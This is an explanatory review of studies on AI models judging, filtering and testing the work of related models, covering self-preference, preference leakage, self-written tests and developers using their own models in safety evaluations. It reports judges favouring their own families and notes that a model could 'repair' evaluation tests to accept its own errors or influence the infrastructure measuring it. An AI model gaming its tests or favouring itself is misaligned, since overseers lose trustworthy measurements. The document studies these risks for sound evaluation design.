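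Later work studied judges and candidates that were related, though neither had taught the other. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used judges from four model families, none of which judged its own answers. Each judge supported the candidate from its own family more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Another follow-up, *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), trained a ranking system on one judge's labels and evaluated it with another. The paper notes that its term "leakage-free" does not cover what the models learned in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

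### Whether the old model may judge the new one

In the first round, both readings of object-based separation of duty bar the model from filtering the programs, because it wrote them. Training then produces a model with different weights, which may or may not count as the same actor. If an actor is an exact set of weights, the new model is a new actor and may filter the old model's programs. But the developers have just trained it to write programs like those, so it is an unsuitable reviewer. The definition of an actor should therefore include a model's fine-tuned descendants.

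The new model is also a target, because somebody has to judge it. The old model did not carry out the training, but it wrote the data. A provenance graph that recorded the training would therefore link the new model to the old one through that data. Under a lineage test, the old model counts as an author of the new model and may not judge it. The scores of around 20% for students and grandchildren are good evidence for this restriction. A digest test would miss the connection.

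It is less clear whether a model that only filtered the data should also count as an ancestor. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge can pass on a trait through scores alone. They told a judge that it loved one animal, such as elephants, and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers that a student model wrote. The student trained only on its own lists and the scores. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, its preferences shifted measurably towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge had been told it loved a different one. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names. The judge and the student began as the same model, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another family.

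Labels can also carry preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that student models trained only on a teacher's answers to ordinary tasks moved towards the teacher's values. A filter gives less information than detailed scores or labels, so its influence is probably weaker than a writer's. A cautious rule would still count a filter as an ancestor, at least when it belongs to the same family as the model being trained.

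### Two generations under a strict lineage rule

Suppose a developer can use five models. A, B and E are unrelated, C is a fine-tuned version of A, and D learned from text that B wrote. Under the rule, a model may not review a target if that model or one of its relatives wrote or filtered material from which the target descends. A writes the first set of programs, B filters them, and the developer fine-tunes A on the result to produce M1. M1 then writes the programs for the next model, M2.

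| Task | Barred | Eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A's programs | A, C | B, D, E |
| Judge M1, after B has filtered its data | A, B, C, D | E |
| Filter M1's programs | M1, A, B, C, D | E |
| Judge M2, after E has filtered its data | Every model | None |

The developer runs out of judges in the second generation. If the rule also bars a model from acting twice on the same line of descent, the developer runs out one step earlier, because E may not filter M1's programs after judging M1. Having many models helps less than having many unrelated families. The first generation uses up two families, each later generation uses up one more, and one family must remain to judge. Three families therefore allow one complete generation, and ten allow eight.

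Even this assumes that unrelated model families exist. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that developers widely train models on other models' outputs, so agreement between two models may come from a shared source. If every such link counted, there might be no eligible judge even for M1, so a workable rule has to limit which links count. The leakage scores suggest barring the writer, its descendants and other models in its series, and testing more distant relatives for favouritism before using them. The developer could also have people judge the final model, or rely on automated tests.

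### When the same model writes the tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. The verdict is the same whoever runs the test, so a developer who filters programs with tests doesn't need to ask whether the reviewer is related to the author. This is a strong answer to the lineage problem, but the developer still has to ask whether whoever wrote the tests is related to the program's author. If a model misunderstands a task, its program and its tests can agree and both be wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misunderstanding, for example by reading its code or tests.

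Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how much a faulty program misleads the model that writes tests for it. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, and also for the repaired versions:

| What the model saw | Tests that demanded the faulty behaviour | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
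| The faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| A description that the model wrote from the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The faulty code and the description | 3.80% | 3.17% |

The description helped only when it replaced the code. So a model that writes tests for its own program should be given the original task but not the program, much as a reviewer benefits from a fresh context.

Hiding the program from the model that writes the tests is not always enough to make the tests reliable. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone. The suites rejected between 13% and 84% of the wrong programs, depending on the model, but a correct program written by a human passed only 30% to 56% of them. Claude Fable 5's suites passed the correct program 56% of the time and wrong programs 87% of the time. If a developer used a filter with those rates on 60 correct and 40 wrong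 programs, about 34 correct and 35 wrong ones would pass, so the correct share of the training data would fall from 60% to about 49%. GLM-5.2's suites passed the correct program 42% of the time and wrong programs 16.5% of the time, which would raise the correct share to about 79%. These figures are rough because the rate for Fable 5's wrong programs comes from only seven projects, and a model's own correct programs may pass its tests more often than a human's do.

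In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test writer's ability seemed to matter more than its independence from the model that wrote the code. The researchers had models repair programs whose behavior had changed after an update to a programming language or database. Tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 33% of its own wrong repairs, while tests by GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model that had not seen the repairs, let through 17%. But on the 21 tasks for which every model had produced usable tests, models' own tests let through 16.1% of their wrong repairs, and other models' tests let through 18.7%. This comparison was small, and the researchers made it after seeing their main results.

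In that experiment, the models chose only the test inputs. The expected answers came from running the old program on the old system, so a model could miss a case but could not mark a wrong answer as correct. This may be why independence mattered so little. A developer who also lets the model supply the expected answers loses that protection.

There is also evidence that models can write good tests for their own work. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared human-written tests with those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a tool it had built itself, and found Claude's no weaker on four measures. Mutation testing, a common way to measure how strong tests are, makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect. It is a better guide than the number of lines the tests run, which can be high even when the tests check almost nothing (*Adversarial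 Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, 2026). But mutation testing treats the existing program as correct, so if the program is wrong from the start, a strong set of tests will enforce the wrong behaviour.

For training data, the rule should therefore apply to whoever supplies the expected answers, but it need not apply to whoever runs the tests. Developers can take the answers from an older program or a published solution where one exists. They can also run each test suite on a program they know to be correct and discard any suite the program fails. This check would have removed between 44% and 70% of the suites in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. For tasks with no known answer, a person has to work out at least some of the expected results without looking at the model's.

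## Evaluations in which a tested model also did the grading

To evaluate models, researchers need someone to supply the correct answers and compare the models' output with them. People do this slowly, so in several studies from 2026 a tested model did part of the grading.

### A study of Claude reviewers that Claude helped to mark

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines how hard a reviewing model has to work to catch code that looks right but is wrong. Claude models have an effort setting that controls how much they think, run and write before they answer. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Coding agents wrote the patches for Django, a Python web framework, and every patch passed the original SWE-bench tests. Stricter tests and a recheck of every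 label then identified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could run code, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the scoring tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium | At high | Correct patches rejected (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 at every setting |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2 or 3 |
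| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2 to 7 |

Every model rejected more wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, but even the best setting accepted 45% of them. Opus 5.5 did almost as well at medium effort as at high effort, and medium effort cost 20% less. Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus 5.5 at medium effort, and cost about 8% as much per review.

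According to the paper's disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic, drafted the text and did much of the coding (sorting reviews and patches into categories). The table lists the model's actions and shows how the looser reading of object-based separation of duty applies to them, with each exact model counted as one actor.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 did | Target | Would the rule bar it? | Did a person check it? |
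|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the patches | 90 patches | No | Yes, the authors checked the labels used to score it |
| Looked for reviews that relied on memory of the official fix | Its own 270 reviews | Yes | No |
| Judged whether the bug report required what the failing test checked | The tests for 52 wrong patches | Only if a patch and its tests count as one target | No |
| Drafted a list of the real defects | The 55 wrong patches | Yes, because it had reviewed them | No, only Sonnet 5.5 did |
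| Coded what the reviews had claimed | Reviews by all three models | Yes for its own, no for the others | No |
| Settled disagreements between the two coders | Pairs of codes, one of them its own | Yes | No |
| Wrote the scripts and computed the statistics | The results of all 810 reviews | Only under a lineage test, because a third of the reviews were its own | Yes, the authors reviewed the analysis |
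| Drew the figures and drafted the paper | The paper | No | Yes, the authors reviewed it |

The clearest breach is in how disagreements were settled. Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded the same reviews independently, and when their codes differed, another run of Opus 5.5 chose between them, so one of the two codes always came from its own model. It saw the codes in random order and without names, but hiding names did not reduce self-preference in the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues.

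The rule would have left the study short of coders. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, Opus wrote 83, Sonnet 77 and Haiku 72. If neither coder could code reviews written by its own model, only Haiku's 72 would have had two coders. If the whole company counted as one actor, no review would have had an eligible coder, and the researchers would have needed people or another developer's models.

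The acceptance rates depend little on this coding, because they come from the tests and the corrected labels. Language-model agents rechecked the labels using written rules. Each of the three authors then checked 30 of the 90, and the first author ruled on every proposed change. The paper does not name the model behind the agents, so nobody can check that step against the rule. The conclusions about effort also hold under the original labels.

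The judgement about the tests matters more. Opus 5.5 decided that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report did not require what the failing test checked, so a reviewer who accepted such a patch may have been right. Leaving out those 32 patches lowers the share of wrong patches accepted at high effort from 45% to 35% for Opus, from 49% to 39% for Sonnet and from 51% to 48% for Haiku. A tested model therefore made the judgement that most improves its own record. The judgement helped Sonnet as much and also weakened the paper's main finding, so it was not simply self-serving. With only 23 wrong patches left, the advantage of high effort over low is no longer statistically clear in any model. Still, a human check would have been most useful at this step, and Shen and colleagues recommend that people redo it.

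### Separating harshness from favouritism

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents grade their own papers and each other's, which makes favouritism measurable. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each produced 39 computer science papers, three on each of 13 topics, choosing the ideas, running the experiments and writing the text. Each agent then scored all 117 papers from 0 to 10, and could read but not change the code and logs behind them.

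The reviewers differed greatly in severity. Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69, a spread of 2.8 points. To tell a lenient reviewer from one that favours itself, Zhang and colleagues arranged the average scores in a matrix, with reviewers in the rows and authors in the columns:

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
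| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code gave its own papers 5.0, whereas Claude Code gave them 3.2 and Codex gave them 1.9. Kimi Code also scored Claude Code's and Codex's papers generously, and higher than its own. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the differences came mostly from each reviewer's general severity, not from agents favouring their own papers.

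With three agents it is possible to test this more closely, because for any two authors there is a third agent that wrote neither set of papers. The third agent's scores show how large the gap between the two sets looks to an outsider:

favouritism = (own papers − rival's papers, as the author scored them) − (the same gap, as the third agent scored it)

Harshness drops out, because a reviewer who takes two points off every paper leaves the gap between any two papers unchanged. The matrix gives six comparisons:

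| Author | Rival | Gap in the author's scores | Gap in the third agent's scores | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Codex | 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6 | 6.2 − 5.7 = 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Code | Kimi Code | 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4 | 2.9 − 1.9 = 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Codex | Claude Code | 3.9 − 2.9 = 1.0 | 5.7 − 6.2 = −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Codex | Kimi Code | 3.9 − 1.9 = 2.0 | 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Kimi Code | Claude Code | 5.0 − 6.2 = −1.2 | 1.9 − 2.9 = −1.0 | −0.2 |
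| Kimi Code | Codex | 5.0 − 5.7 = −0.7 | 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8 | +0.1 |

Claude Code and Kimi Code show little or no favouritism, which fits the researchers' conclusion, but Codex is an exception. Relative to its rivals' papers, Codex scored its own more than a point higher than the third agent did. It also ranked its own papers above Claude Code's, while both other reviewers ranked them below.

Codex may have had a good reason to rate its own papers higher. People who inspected the papers found that results or methods did not match the code and logs in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Reviewers had instructions to reject papers with such faults. If Codex followed those instructions more strictly than the others did, its papers deserved their lead by its standards. The matrix can be used to distinguish favouritism from harshness, but not from a different view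 of what makes a good paper.

The matrix also shows how a simple ban on self-review could distort the ranking. With all three reviewers, Claude Code's papers average 4.57, Codex's 4.53 and Kimi Code's 3.37. If each agent could not score its own papers, those averages would become 4.55, 4.85 and 2.55. Codex would move into first place because its papers would no longer be scored by the harshest reviewer, Codex itself. Kimi Code would drop by 0.8 points because it would lose its most lenient reviewer. Organisers who bar self-review therefore have to correct for harshness first, or they will reward agents that score every paper harshly.

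### Judges with an answer key

Nobody knew the right score for those 117 papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) instead used known errors, planting 357 of them in copies of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to reversed conclusions. Twelve AI systems reviewed the copies. Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then read each review and voted on whether it had found each planted error.

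Eight of the twelve systems used models from only one of the three companies, so each had one judge from its own family and two from outside. For each of these eight, the researchers took the share of errors that the same-family judge credited it with finding and subtracted the average of the other two judges' figures. For example, if a Claude judge credits a Claude reviewer with finding 55% of the errors and the other judges' figures are 53% and 51%, the difference is +3 points.

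Favouritism would make the average difference positive. Across the eight systems, it was −1.4 points in astrophysics and −0.2 points in machine learning. Adjusting for each judge's overall generosity hardly changed either figure, and no 95% interval extended above +0.7 points. Zubeldia and colleagues also looked at the votes in which only one of the three judges credited the reviewer. That judge would come from the reviewer's own family a third of the time if family made no difference, and more often if there were favouritism. The actual share was 17% in astrophysics and 24% in machine learning.

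This is good evidence, but it concerns an easy kind of judging. The judges had a description of each planted error and only had to look for it in the review. Their votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. A second panel had the harder task of deciding, without an answer key, whether general objections to the unaltered papers were mistaken. Its members' votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. The same-family test did not cover this second panel, where a judge's own taste could affect the result more.

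The test could not cover Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewing system, either. Skepthical combines models from all three companies, so every judge was related to it. The researchers argue that a judge inclined to favour its family would have shown this with the other systems. A ban on same-company judging would have left Skepthical with no judge from the panel. Without the Google judge, and with tied votes counted as misses, Skepthical's detection rate in astrophysics fell from 70.6% to 63.3%, a change several times larger than the average same-family difference.

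One of the researchers also marked the decisions for a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a review with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed. Five cases are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if all three judges were slightly too generous. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal a leniency they share.

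### One model family on both sides of a comparison

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) compared ordinary requests to a coding agent with written contracts that also limited the work and specified what evidence the agent had to report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 completed 64 runs, and three instances of Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each run. A constant bias in the reviews cancels out when the two kinds of request are compared. Sonnet had done 42 of the runs itself, so a ban on self-review would have removed 126 of the 192 reviews.

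Schmalbach lists this "in-family bias" among the study's weaknesses and discloses that a Claude model also built the tasks, ran the agents, computed the statistics and drafted the paper.

The reviewers rated the evidence in the agents' reports at 3.90 out of 5 after ordinary requests and 4.73 after contracts. If Sonnet added half a point to every report by a Claude model, both ratings would rise equally and the gain from contracts would still be 0.83. A bias toward features that the contracts asked for would not cancel out. One such feature, a list of known limitations, appeared in 80% of the reports written under a contract and in none of the others. If Claude models rate such lists more highly than human readers do, part of the gain reflects that bias.

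Some of the evidence came from hidden tests and other automatic checks rather than a judge. These showed that all 64 runs had succeeded, with or without a contract, so any benefit of the contract was in the reporting.

Using three reviewers helped correct random errors. One reviewer blamed a run for a fault from a different task, and taking the median of the three scores removed the error. Using three copies of one model does not protect against a mistake that all three make.

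### Developers that use their own models to test their models

AI developers also use their own models in the safety assessments they publish with new releases. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model through Claude Code to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the card, quotes its warning of a "potential risk where a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure" that measures its capabilities, and objects that Anthropic acknowledged this circularity without resolving it.

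Object-based separation of duty does not obviously forbid a model from taking a test whose software it edited, because taking a test is not acting on the test software. A lineage test does catch this, because the score descends from software that the model edited, so the model helped to produce its own result. Even without any intent to cheat, a model that misunderstands a task could "repair" a test so that the test accepts the misunderstanding. One safeguard would be to retest an older model with known scores on the repaired software and check whether its scores change.

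Anthropic also delegates much of the questioning and grading to AI models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its main test of model behaviour, describes 2,300 sessions for each tested model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour, such as honesty.

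A model that grades another model's outputs may still be closely related to it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later report, points out that the evaluators came largely from the same family as the tested model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

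In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse on this audit than an Opus model, so the audit can produce unwelcome results. But if the judge is a Claude model that is lenient towards all Claude models, comparing two of them will not reveal the leniency. Anthropic was more cautious about a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, which it called inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated.

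The card also mentions outside testing by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Such tests are valuable, but they do not necessarily check the developer's judge. The most direct check would be for outsiders to re-score a sample of the same audit sessions and compare their scores with the judge's.

### Shared errors that a favouritism test cannot detect

Like the audit of peer reviewers, *CAREBench* (2026) found little favouritism. It tested how models handle risks to children, and its three judges were also among the models tested. The results showed no strong pattern of judges reporting fewer failures for their own model families, which favouritism should have produced. The judge's quality was a more visible problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the least stable results when used alone and agreed least with human markers.

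Where favouritism is this small, barring self-grading may do more harm than good. It can remove a capable judge, leave a panel with tied votes, or change the ranking because reviewers differ in harshness. As with code review, the replacement may be much worse at the task. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. An organisation that replaced GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro to avoid a bias of a point or two would make its checking far weaker.

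This argument depends on the task. The judges tested by Ansari and colleagues all favoured their own medical answers, but they had to make subjective ratings of quality, whereas the audit's judges looked for a listed error. A clear answer key probably explains much of the difference, although Pombal and colleagues found some self-preference even when the criteria were objective. An organisation can't assume that a judge that was fair on one task will be fair on another.

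A test for favouritism measures only the difference between judges, so it misses errors they share. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and the model and two unrelated judges all pass the same 12. The measured favouritism is zero, but the evaluation still counts 12 wrong answers as right. Barring the model from the panel would not change this, because the other two judges pass the same 12 answers. This is a realistic case, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

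Zhang and colleagues found a possible example. The automated reviewers gave papers credit for reporting negative results honestly, which the researchers thought human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. If all the agents share that tendency, it raises the scores in every row of the matrix without showing up as favouritism, and only a comparison with human judgement could reveal it.

That comparison does not need to cover every verdict. If people check 50 verdicts chosen at random and find no errors, the judge's error rate on that task is very probably below 6%. Checking a similar sample of the codes in the study of Claude reviewers would have shown how accurate the codes were, which the agreement between two Claude models could not show.
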